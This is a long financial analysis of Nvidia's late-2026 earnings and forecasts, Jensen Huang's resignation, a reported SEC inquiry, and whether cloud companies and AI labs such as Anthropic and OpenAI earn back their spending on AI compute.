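Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, 12% more than in the October quarter. But TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which reprints Nvidia's release, notes that the next quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would grow only 4%. In August, Nvidia had forecast 12% growth with no extra week. Its forecasts tend to be cautious, and it beat the August one by $7.8 billion, so the actual slowdown may be much smaller or may not happen.

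The warning about margins now looks better founded. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the January quarter, about three points lower than in October. On $130 billion of revenue, three points is roughly $4 billion of gross profit. Shilov reports that rising costs also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, so customers will presumably pay some of the increase.

Nvidia also raised its fiscal 2028 growth forecast to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). The outlook in the release covers only the next quarter and doesn't give this number. Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, confirms that the company raised its target for the year by tens of billions of dollars.

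If Nvidia's revenue for the January quarter is $130 billion, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would then bring fiscal 2028 revenue to around $740 billion, an average of $185 billion a quarter, which is 60% more than Nvidia sold in the October quarter. Growth of 70% would bring it to about $720 billion.

### Promises to suppliers

Nvidia has backed these forecasts with its own money. It doesn't own the factories that make its chips, so it has to reserve parts and production capacity far in advance. By the August report, its supply commitments (purchases it has promised to make) had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion. According to secwatch.observer, they reached $390 billion in November.

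A year earlier, the commitments were $50.3 billion, according to the finance chief's commentary, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces. That equaled about ten months of Nvidia's cost of goods sold at the time. The $390 billion equals about 40 months at the October 2026 rate, assuming that Nvidia counts the commitments in the same way. Even if sales grow as fast as Nvidia forecasts and margins stay near 71.5%, the commitments cover nearly two years of those costs.

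Nvidia has reserved extra parts since August. This is better evidence of what its managers believe than anything Huang said on a call, because they will lose a lot of money if they are wrong. It also fits the higher growth forecast, because if supply was limiting sales in August, the extra parts would let Nvidia forecast faster growth.

The same commitments would make Nvidia's losses much larger if demand fell. Nvidia had a smaller loss of this kind in early 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. That charge came from losing one product in one country, when Nvidia's commitments were a fraction of today's. If its largest customers cut their orders at the same time, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers, and it would have to renegotiate, find other buyers or write off what it couldn't sell.

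### The resignation

Huang resigned on 12 November with immediate effect and also left the board. NVIDIA gave no reason in its statement. Kress filled in for him while remaining finance chief, and the board appointed Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, as its first chair.

The reasons press reports give for Huang's resignation concern his personal conduct, not weak demand for chips. Reuters reported that he resigned after revelations of extramarital affairs, including with two Nvidia employees and with a Chinese businesswoman whom US agencies are examining for possible ties to Chinese intelligence. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reported that the board had said on the Sunday before the resignation that it would investigate Huang's relationship with a technology executive. Wired's unnamed sources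 said the board had become frustrated with his lack of candor, according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026).

Huang said on 17 November that he would be "honoured" to return if the board thought it best. Global News' *Nvidia slams the door on former CEO amid blowout earnings report* reports that the company ruled that out the same day and refused to take questions about his departure.

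Huang's exit matters for forecasts. Reuters described his three decades of control over customer deals and relations with Washington, and reported that analysts saw execution as a bigger risk than near-term demand. A new chief executive may also be less willing to finance customers. In the November release, Kress spoke of Nvidia's momentum, people and products, but did not repeat that compute is revenue or address whether customers make a profit.

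### The reported SEC investigation

Reuters reported on 20 November that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is examining Nvidia's accounting practices. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026) quotes the Reuters report as citing "two people briefed on the matter". The New York Times reported a day later that the inquiry was at an early stage, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, which added that it could end without charges. The Wall Street Journal had also reported on the investigation but couldn't establish its precise focus.

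Little is known about what the SEC is looking at, so connecting the inquiry to Nvidia's receivables, its investments in customers or Huang's resignation would be guesswork. An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and Nvidia itself disclosed the rise in receivables.

The evidence does not yet include Nvidia's detailed quarterly report, the 10-Q. Nvidia usually files it on the day it announces results, but Oreskovic reported that on 17 November the company said it would do so in "the coming weeks". The notes to a 10-Q normally give more detail on large customers, commitments and guarantees than a press release does, so they are the natural place to check the company's explanation for the slower payments.

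Nvidia's shares opened 12% to 14% lower on 12 November and recovered much of the loss by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). They fell again on 20 November, by about 13% at one point, on a day when the Nasdaq also lost more than 4.5%. By then the stock had declined for seven weeks in a row, its longest losing streak since 2008. The slide had started more than a month before Huang left, so the resignation and the accounting reports can't explain all of it.

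### What a supplier's sales can prove

Nvidia's results are strong evidence that companies want its chips and can find the money to buy them. Sales doubled in a year at a margin of about 75%, inventories stayed in proportion to sales, and Nvidia collected most of the cash from those sales.

Nvidia's results are much weaker evidence that the buyers make a profit. If half of the data centers now under construction were never going to earn back their cost, Nvidia's accounts for October 2026 would look almost the same, because customers pay the same price for a chip whether or not they will profit from it. The difference would show up later, in smaller orders, unpaid bills and cancelled contracts.

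The best argument that Nvidia's sales show its customers are making money is that many of them have bought before. The hyperscalers have rented out Nvidia's chips for years, so they know what the chips earn, and they bought 71% more. Companies that had lost money on their first purchase would normally be more careful with the next. But a cloud company may also buy because it fears losing customers to a rival, or because it expects future models to earn far more than present ones. And since securing a site can take two or three years, some of the chips delivered in October went into buildings planned long before anyone knew what tokens would sell for in 2026. The argument is weaker for buyers outside the hyperscale group, whose purchases have almost tripled in a year, because many of their chips are too new for them to know whether the investment will pay off.

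Huang's claim is true only if Nvidia's customers earn more from AI than they spend on it, and Nvidia's revenue shows only part of what they spend. They bought $107.6 billion of data center equipment in the October quarter. If they use it for five years, they need to earn about $21.5 billion a year from it, after paying for electricity, buildings, staff and interest, to recover the purchase price. Nvidia also sold them equipment in the previous quarter and expects to sell them more by January.

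## Do cloud companies earn back what they spend on AI chips?

On NVIDIA's August call, Kress argued that the chips pay off for the hyperscalers. She said their revenue grew faster and their profit margins widened as new capacity came online. She also put the cloud industry's *backlog*, the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received, at more than $2 trillion. If that figure is right, the five largest companies have good reason to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, because many of the customers have already signed.

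Those two years of spending add up to $2.1 trillion, about as much as the whole backlog. The companies will collect the backlog over many years and pay for electricity and staff out of it, so the contracts signed by August couldn't cover the spending on their own. That doesn't prove the spending is a mistake, because the companies will sign new contracts and they use much of the capacity for their own products.

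The budgets have also grown quickly. In *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year*, published in February, Oreskovic (2026) asked how long this growth could continue. He calculated that the five companies' spending would reach $2.8 trillion in 2028 if it kept doubling each year. Kress's figure for 2027 is only about $100 billion below the $1.4 trillion that the first doubling would produce.

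### Cloud revenue and cash

Nvidia is right about revenue. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, took in $33.17 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*. That was 48% more than a year earlier. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) notes that growth had been 43% in the previous quarter and that Microsoft expects up to 50% in the next. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.71 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Cash is king as investors draw new battle lines* (2026), a Reuters report. Businesses this large rarely grow so fast, and these could hardly have done it without many new chips.

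Microsoft's margins fit Kress's description too. Figures in its results release, *FY27 Q1*, imply that operating profit rose from about 49% of revenue to nearly 50% in a year. But that margin covers the whole company, including its very profitable office software. Margins also react slowly to a building boom because a company charges the cost of a chip against profit over several years, while cash flow shows the cost much sooner.

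The table compares the two companies' cash in the September quarter. The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones.

| | Microsoft | Alphabet (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $33.2bn | $30.7bn |
| Growth in a year | 48% | over 100% |
| Cash from operations | about $58bn | about $42bn |
| Capital expenditure, paid in cash | $39.4bn | about $51bn |
| Share of operating cash spent this way | 68% | 121% |
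| Free cash flow | $18.6bn | –$9.1bn |

Alphabet's cloud business grew faster, but the company still spent $9 billion more than it took in, its second quarter in a row of negative free cash flow. In February it planned to spend up to $185 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. By October it had raised the upper limit to $205 billion and said spending would rise significantly again in 2027. Growth in search revenue, which pays for much of this spending, slowed to 12%, below the 14.7% analysts expected.

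Microsoft's free cash flow was much stronger, nearly $10 billion above analysts' forecasts, but part of the improvement may be temporary. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company had expected capital spending of more than $50 billion but spent $45.2 billion, including leased equipment. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that some outside suppliers of computing capacity would deliver later than planned. The cash part of the spending was 14.3%, or about $6.6 billion, below forecasts, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the surprise in free cash flow. Microsoft will presumably spend much of that money in later quarters.

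The other large spenders are closer to Alphabet's position. Oracle plans to cap its outside financing and expects positive cash flow only in the second half of its fiscal 2028, which ends in May 2028. Its shares rose nearly 11% on the news, so investors must have feared worse. Meta beat forecasts for revenue growth in October, but investors paid more attention to how much cash it was using. Huang's slogan is hard to apply to Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising. Better AI may help it choose and sell ads, but its accounts don't separate that gain from other influences on ad sales.

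Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide between the biggest spenders, with infrastructure costs pushing some of Microsoft's rivals toward the capital markets. Dan Ives, an analyst who supports the spending, conceded in August that the debt problem "is not going away", although he thought AI was bringing in money sooner than expected (Estrada, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, 2026).

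When a cloud company has negative cash flow, its income from earlier chips isn't yet large enough to buy the next ones, so it has to use other income, savings or borrowed money. Its data centers may still be profitable, just as a profitable bakery can run short of cash if it opens ten new shops in a year.

### Who signed the contracts?

Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, about a third of the industry total that Kress gave. It had grown 73%, or about $286 billion, in a year. In October 2025, early in that 12-month period, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to dasTECHNO's German report *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That promise was almost as large as the entire increase, though the two don't overlap exactly, since OpenAI has used some of those services by now and other contracts have started and ended. In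 January 2026, Hood put OpenAI's share of the backlog at about 45%.

Microsoft's new commercial orders fell 12% in the September quarter from a year earlier. 凤凰网 attributes the drop to an unusually large Azure order in the year-earlier quarter. That explanation is harmless, but it shows how much a single contract can move the total.

The available figures give only a rough upper limit of about two-thirds for Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of the industry's $2 trillion backlog. Parekh put Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion. OpenAI promised $250 billion to Microsoft and, according to press reports in 2025, about $300 billion to Oracle. The upper limit assumes that all of these commitments are in the backlog. The real share must be lower, because some of the money is for suppliers other than cloud companies, cloud companies have already delivered some of the services,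 and some of Anthropic's contracts may be newer than Kress's figure. Judging by Microsoft, a share near half is plausible.

A contract's value depends on the customer's ability to pay. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion of revenue in the September quarter, about 11% of its total. In the fiscal year to June 2026, OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion, or about $6 billion a quarter. The figure was probably below that average a year ago. If so, OpenAI has supplied more than 25% of Microsoft's revenue growth since then.

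At the September rate, OpenAI owes Microsoft $40 billion a year, including a share of OpenAI's revenue. That revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in the autumn. OpenAI also has to pay Oracle, other suppliers and its staff, so much of the money it pays cloud companies must come from investors. dasTECHNO adds that OpenAI's unpaid bills at Microsoft rose from $6 billion to $7.2 billion between June and September. That equals about 66 days of charges at the September rate, which is not alarming by itself.

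AI companies other than OpenAI also pay for compute with investors' money. Kress told analysts that venture capital funding for AI had exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that the companies spend roughly 70% of such funding on compute. She offered this as evidence of healthy demand, but it implies that about $280 billion of the demand for compute came from people buying shares in AI companies, not from people buying tokens. The startups will take longer than six months to spend that money. If the funding stopped, cloud companies would lose revenue even if every business kept using AI.

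Microsoft is aware of its reliance on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts in October, "I want the breadth," and said the company might sell capacity to large customers if the price was right. Three months earlier, *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) relayed an analysis that attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. If the analysis used the $24.1 billion figure for revenue from OpenAI, Microsoft's AI revenue for the fiscal year was about $34 billion, less than it spent on equipment and buildings in the September quarter alone.

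The broader evidence is more encouraging. Hood said customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply, and that prices for tokens from high-quality models on Foundry, its service for business customers, had been better than expected. If Microsoft can fill its data centers with work from thousands of ordinary companies, losing OpenAI would hurt it much less.

### What does a gigawatt cost, and what does it earn?

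Company accounts mix AI with everything else, so it helps to look at a single data center. Huang told CJ Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald in August that a gigawatt of capacity cost about $60 billion, up from perhaps $30 billion five years earlier. With Vera Rubin, $40 billion of that goes to Nvidia. The rest pays for land, buildings, cooling and other equipment.

To turn this into a yearly cost, suppose the Nvidia equipment lasts 5 years and the rest lasts 20, the site draws its full gigawatt all year, and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour. The assumption about lifetimes matters most.

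| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment | $40bn ÷ 5 | $8.0bn |
| Buildings and other equipment | $20bn ÷ 20 | $1.0bn |
| Electricity | 8.76 million MWh × $80 | $0.7bn |
| Total before interest and staff | | $9.7bn |

Electricity is only 7% of the total, and the chips are by far the largest expense.

Cloud companies don't publish their income per gigawatt, but it can be estimated from what AI labs pay them. The analyst Tunguz quoted put Anthropic's compute cost at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so its suppliers must receive roughly $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Dividing the bill by the average of the two capacities gives a similar figure, about $13 billion per gigawatt.

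Most of that capacity was older than Vera Rubin and cheaper to build. A Blackwell site needs about $25 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt, so it would cost about $45 billion if the other costs were the same as for Vera Rubin. An owner who collects $10 billion to $15 billion a year in rent would get the $45 billion back in three to five years, after paying for electricity but before paying for staff and interest. It's a good investment if the chips bring in rent for six years, but a bad one if they stop after three.

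At the same rents, a Vera Rubin site would take four to six and a half years to earn back its cost. Its owner can presumably charge more, because the machines produce many more tokens from the same power, but the rent has to rise by a third to match Blackwell's payback period. Huang hopes the cost per gigawatt will keep climbing, and told Rakers that fitting $1 trillion of compute into one gigawatt would be "a fantastic outcome". That would be good for customers only if their income per gigawatt rose as quickly as the cost.

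None of this is close to the payback in "less than a year" that Huang had heard about. To return $60 billion in one year, a one-gigawatt site would need at least that much cash after running costs, which is four to six times what the labs appear to pay per gigawatt. Rental prices lead to the same conclusion. Kress said an Ohio site with 4.25 gigawatts could hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or some 350,000 per gigawatt. At that density, an owner who rents out every chip around the clock needs about $3.14 per GPU-hour to cover the yearly cost of $9.7 billion. Recovering the full $60 billion in a year would take nearly $20 per GPU-hour.

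(The same density gives an idea of Amazon's bet. Kress announced that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028. This would take about 5.7 gigawatts, and more than $220 billion of Nvidia equipment if all of it cost as much as Vera Rubin.)

Alphabet's accounts also count against a one-year payback. The company spent $91 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. If its data centers paid for themselves in a year, it should have had about $91 billion of extra cash in 2026. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue did grow by more than $15 billion, or over $60 billion at an annual rate, which is the best evidence for Huang's general argument in any of these accounts. But even if all of that had been profit, it would not have covered the 2025 spending. Some of that spending went to search and to training Google's own models, and some of the new buildings may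 not have opened yet, so the payback on the cloud spending alone could be faster.

One calculation comes close to Huang's figure. The analyst quoted by Tunguz credited Anthropic with revenue of up to $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt, and Huang spoke of "$50 billion data centers". Dividing that cost by that revenue gives a payback of about a year. Huang may have heard a similar calculation. It would apply only to a company that owned the data center, sold the tokens itself, used none of the capacity for training, and had almost no other costs. A cloud company that rents its chips to an AI lab receives what the lab pays for compute, not the lab's revenue.

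### The neoclouds and their lenders

Neoclouds face the same costs per gigawatt as the hyperscalers. Kress expected them to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later. At $45 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, the extra 5 gigawatts would cost $225 billion to $300 billion, most of which the neoclouds have to borrow.

Interest can turn a profit into a loss. Suppose a neocloud borrows $48 billion of the $60 billion for a Vera Rubin site at 9%. It owes about $4.3 billion of interest in the first year, which raises that year's cost from $9.7 billion to $14 billion before staff costs. At a rent of $13 billion a year, the neocloud would lose money, while a hyperscaler that didn't need to borrow would make a decent profit.

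In the third quarter of 2025, revenue at CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, more than doubled from a year earlier to about $1.36 billion, and the company made an operating profit of $52 million. But net interest cost it $311 million, 23% of revenue, leaving a net loss of $110 million. A fast-growing company pays interest on some equipment before it can rent it out, so its results should improve when growth slows, but lenders have to believe that the chips will still be worth renting by then.

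Lenders usually want one reliable customer to commit to a site's whole capacity for years. For neoclouds that prefer to serve many customers, Nvidia has begun to guarantee part of the income. Some of the reliable customers are hyperscalers, which Kress said buy neocloud capacity to supplement their own. This helps explain why late deliveries by outside suppliers reduced Microsoft's spending.

### How long does a chip last?

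*Depreciation* is the share of an asset's cost that a company charges against profit each year. A $40 billion set of chips costs $6.7 billion a year if the company assumes a life of six years, and $13.3 billion if it assumes three. The company has paid the $40 billion either way, so the assumption changes only when the cost reduces its profits.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American mortgage market before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their earnings by lengthening the assumed lives of their computing equipment while buying chips that Nvidia replaces with better ones every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would overstate Oracle's earnings by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

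The companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, partly because AI technology was changing quickly. Both assumptions can be right only if the two companies use their servers very differently.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers assume a chip lasts four to six years because that is how long it stays useful. It said the A100, released in 2020, was still heavily used and making money for its owners. Burry answered that a chip can be heavily used and still not be worth much. Airlines sometimes keep old, fuel-inefficient planes flying when they can't get new ones, but that doesn't make the old planes good investments.

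The evidence from 2026 favors Nvidia so far. In March 2025, Huang joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, you wouldn't be able to give away its predecessor, Hopper. Blackwell has since shipped in enormous volume, but Kress said in August 2026 that every cloud was fully using its Nvidia compute. If that includes the first Hopper chips, which went on sale in 2022, they were still in demand after nearly four years. Rental prices also appear to have been strong, judging by the $5 billion Anthropic paid for expensive short-term compute in the third quarter.

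These are conditions in a shortage, however, and Burry's objection is about what happens when it ends. Nvidia tells buyers that Vera Rubin makes tokens up to 35 times more cheaply than the last generation, and tells lenders that the chips they finance will hold their value. Both claims can be true while customers buy every token produced. Once supply catches up with demand, cheap tokens from new machines will also set the price of tokens from old machines.

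For example, a gigawatt of AI chips might earn about $16 billion a year at $1 per million tokens. If the price fell to 10 cents, the same chips would earn $1.6 billion. Their owner would keep them running, since electricity costs only $0.7 billion, and could truthfully report that they were fully used. But the income would cover only a fifth of the $8 billion yearly depreciation. If the price fell to about 3 cents, the income wouldn't cover the electricity. An owner who can't get more electricity might remove the chips well before then, to make room for machines that produce ten times as many tokens from the same supply.

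The next table shows how much the result depends on the assumed life. It uses the Vera Rubin site described earlier and a rent of $15 billion a year, the top of the estimated range.

| Assumed life of the chips | Depreciation of the chips per year | Profit before interest and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $6.7bn | $6.6bn |
| 5 years | $8.0bn | $5.3bn |
| 4 years | $10.0bn | $3.3bn |
| 3 years | $13.3bn | about zero |

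The site takes in the same cash in every row. If the chips earn this rent for six years, they bring in about $86 billion after electricity, more than the $60 billion the site cost. If they earn it for only three years, they bring in $43 billion, which covers the cost of the chips but leaves almost nothing for the buildings.

The difference would matter less to a large, diversified company. About three-quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capital spending in the September quarter went to short-lived assets such as chips, a pace of $136 billion a year. Writing off a year of that spending over three years instead of six would add about $23 billion to costs in the first year, or 12% of Microsoft's current operating profit. If spending stayed level, the gap would grow to about $68 billion in the third year. It would then shrink to zero by the sixth year, because the three-year charge would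 stop rising once the oldest chips were fully written off, while the six-year charge would keep climbing.

A long assumed life therefore inflates reported profits most when spending is growing quickly, as it is now. Burry made his estimate before the hyperscalers raised their 2026 budgets, so if he is right about how long the equipment lasts, his $176 billion figure is probably too low. If the hyperscalers' 2027 budgets are split between short-lived and other assets as Microsoft's is, depreciating the short-lived assets over three years instead of six would add about $160 billion a year in depreciation from those budgets alone.

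The accounts for 2026 can't settle the dispute, because most of the chips are new and the shortage keeps up demand for the old ones. Kress expects supply to remain tight until at least January 2028. By then the earliest Blackwell systems will be about three years old, and much of the equipment cloud companies are buying now will have several years of its assumed useful life left.

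## Are the AI labs' tokens profitable?

On NVIDIA's August call, Huang said of the frontier labs that "their margins are fantastic, they're generating profitable tokens", and that only the amount of compute limited them. A little earlier, Kress had said that the labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. These statements can both be true, even though a business with fantastic margins might be expected to pay for its own equipment, because "profitable" can mean at least three things here.

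A lab makes a *token profit* if it sells tokens for more than they cost to produce. It makes a *company profit* if its revenue also covers the cost of training, research, staff and serving free users. A model reaches *payback* if it earns more while it is on sale than it cost to develop.

The accounts below belong to an invented lab and show how far apart these can be.

| Invented lab, one year | $ million |
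|---|---|
| Sales of tokens and subscriptions | 100 |
| Compute for paying customers | –40 |
| **Left after direct costs** | **60** |
| Compute for free users | –10 |
| Compute for training and research | –50 |
| Staff and everything else | –25 |
| **Company result** | **–25** |

The lab has a gross margin of 60% but still loses $25 million. If the model it sells this year cost $30 million to develop last year, the $60 million left after direct costs covers that twice. Subtracting the cost of staff and free users as well leaves only $25 million, which is less than the model cost to develop. If customers leave for a better rival after four months, the model brings in only $20 million after direct costs, even before staff and free users are counted.

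How worrying the loss is depends on whether the lab must keep spending the $50 million on training and research. If it could cut that spending once its models were good enough, the rest of the business would be healthy. But if customers leave any lab whose model is a few months out of date, training is a running cost, like electricity.

### Anthropic

Anthropic published its financial results in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It added third-quarter results a week later, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The table's first-half compute figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and its third-quarter compute figures come from 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026). The first-quarter amounts follow from the half-year totals.

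| 2026 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | –$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | –$0.6bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | –13% | 19% | 15% |

In the third quarter, Anthropic had 42 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying for all its compute, including training. Serving customers took only part of that compute, so on average Anthropic's tokens sold for a good deal more than the compute behind them cost. This is strong evidence that the tokens are profitable, but the 42 cents doesn't account for the share that cloud companies keep of the sales they make for Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those companies.

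The exact gross margin is harder to establish. Kahn put the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion in the first half and the compute for developing future models at $9.7 billion. These add up to $12.1 billion, but the filing lists only $8.9 billion for all compute. The figures would be consistent if the $9.7 billion were the whole research budget, including salaries. In that case, nearly three-quarters of the compute would have gone to research and training, and serving customers would have cost only 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

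Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimated a much lower gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That would mean $6.5 billion of direct costs, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for the quarter. The margin estimate was too low unless the cloud companies' share was very large.

Anthropic as a company was profitable in only one of the past seven quarters, the second quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). Over the first nine months of 2026, it came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue.

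Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on the $5.0 billion of short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It would have had no operating loss if the short-term compute had cost about 11% less.

The adjusted margin excludes both the donation charges and Anthropic's stock pay for staff. Excluding the donations is reasonable because they have little to do with selling AI, but stock pay is a real cost, since employees would otherwise want cash. If only the $2.0 billion in donation charges is added back, Anthropic made about $1.4 billion in the quarter, or 8% of revenue, which is respectable for a company growing this fast but hardly "fantastic".

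The trend across the quarters is less favorable. Each extra dollar of revenue came with 32 cents of extra compute cost from the first quarter to the second, and 80 cents from the second to the third. Some of the new compute went into research and may pay off later, but a lab that spends 80 cents on compute for its next dollar of sales has only 20 cents left for other expenses and profit.

(Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half looks catastrophic and says little about the business. Of that, $72.4 billion is an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into its shares, and when the company's value rose, the accounts recorded the notes' higher value as a cost. No cash left the company. The same kind of charge made up $34 billion of its $42 billion net loss in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.)

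Anthropic's cash flow was better than its operating result. The company collected $3.9 billion from operations in the first half and spent $482 million on equipment, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, as Tully calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable on this basis and notes that it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion.

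That counts against the idea that Anthropic is burning through its investors' money. But its equipment spending is low because it has rented nearly all its compute. It now plans to buy chips for some data centers itself, which will mean paying cash up front for machines that earn revenue over several years.

### Anthropic's customers and its obligations

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, some $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. The rest was spread fairly widely across other customers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 had each spent more than $10 million.

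Rijo also gives a net revenue retention of roughly 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. They can cut that spending quickly, because about 80% of revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by use. Kahn found only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in the filing, less than Anthropic earned in the second quarter alone. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later caught violating its usage policies, so it will presumably lose some of that revenue by enforcing those policies.

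Anthropic, however, has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months to the end of September 2027. If quarterly revenue stayed at its latest level, the company would bring in about $68 billion over that period, less than it owes. To keep these payments at 58% of revenue, it would need about $120 billion of sales. It would easily reach that at its third-quarter growth rate, but the prospectus says growth will slow.

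About $214 billion of the commitments may never fall due, because they either depend on conditions such as the supplier securing financing or finishing the site, or come with a right to cancel before the deal takes effect.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures become public through leaks and its own selective statements. The best available are its audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion, and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar it took in, and almost half of its spending went to Microsoft.

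Things had improved only a little by the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for the quarter at about $10 billion and Anthropic's at 1.7 times that. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion. That loss was larger than Anthropic's total losses over its whole history, and it means OpenAI spent about $2.35 per dollar of revenue.

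Part of that loss may be stock pay, but OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. Someone familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years at that rate. OpenAI isn't about to run out of money, but the company as a whole isn't profitable.

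OpenAI may still make a profit on its tokens. Its total compute bill doesn't show whether it does, because the bill also covers training and a very large number of free users, and the company hasn't published the split. By a rough calculation, tokens cost about 41 cents per million if a gigawatt rents for $13 billion a year, each megawatt produces 1 million tokens per second, and the chips are never idle.

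That leaves a wide margin at Terra's average price of $2.91. At Luna's 29 cents, OpenAI makes money only if the chips produce at least 1.4 million tokens per second per megawatt. The chips may well reach that rate, because small models run much faster than large ones. OpenAI probably sells most of its metered tokens above cost, but unlike Anthropic's, its accounts don't prove it.

### Annualized revenue and the December report

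Forlini wrote in Fortune on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue remained at roughly $50 billion. In October the company had expected to reach $70 billion or more by year-end, according to 虎嗅网.

OpenAI told Fortune in response that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It said that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was growing quickly, and that the industry was still at an early stage. OpenAI did not dispute the $50 billion in this response. Advertising is small so far, at an annualized $3 billion, about 6% of the total. The growth in business sales is more impressive, but it happened before the reported stall.

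The poor reception of GPT-6.2 can't fully explain the stall, because revenue had been flat since the end of September and OpenAI didn't release the model until 17 November.

Annualized figures also need care, because a growing company's annualized revenue is well above what it has actually earned. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, or $40 billion over four such quarters, but its annualized revenue at the end of that quarter was already near $50 billion.

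The same arithmetic makes the December news look less bad. If OpenAI's revenue stays at an annualized $50 billion from October to December, it will total about $12.5 billion for the quarter, 25% more than in the previous one. Headlines about "stagnating" revenue and 25% growth could both be accurate for those three months.

A company can annualize its revenue from a quarter, a month or, as Forlini notes, a single day. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation, but Landymore reports that it combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. The projection is a guess, since customers who pay by use can stop whenever they like.

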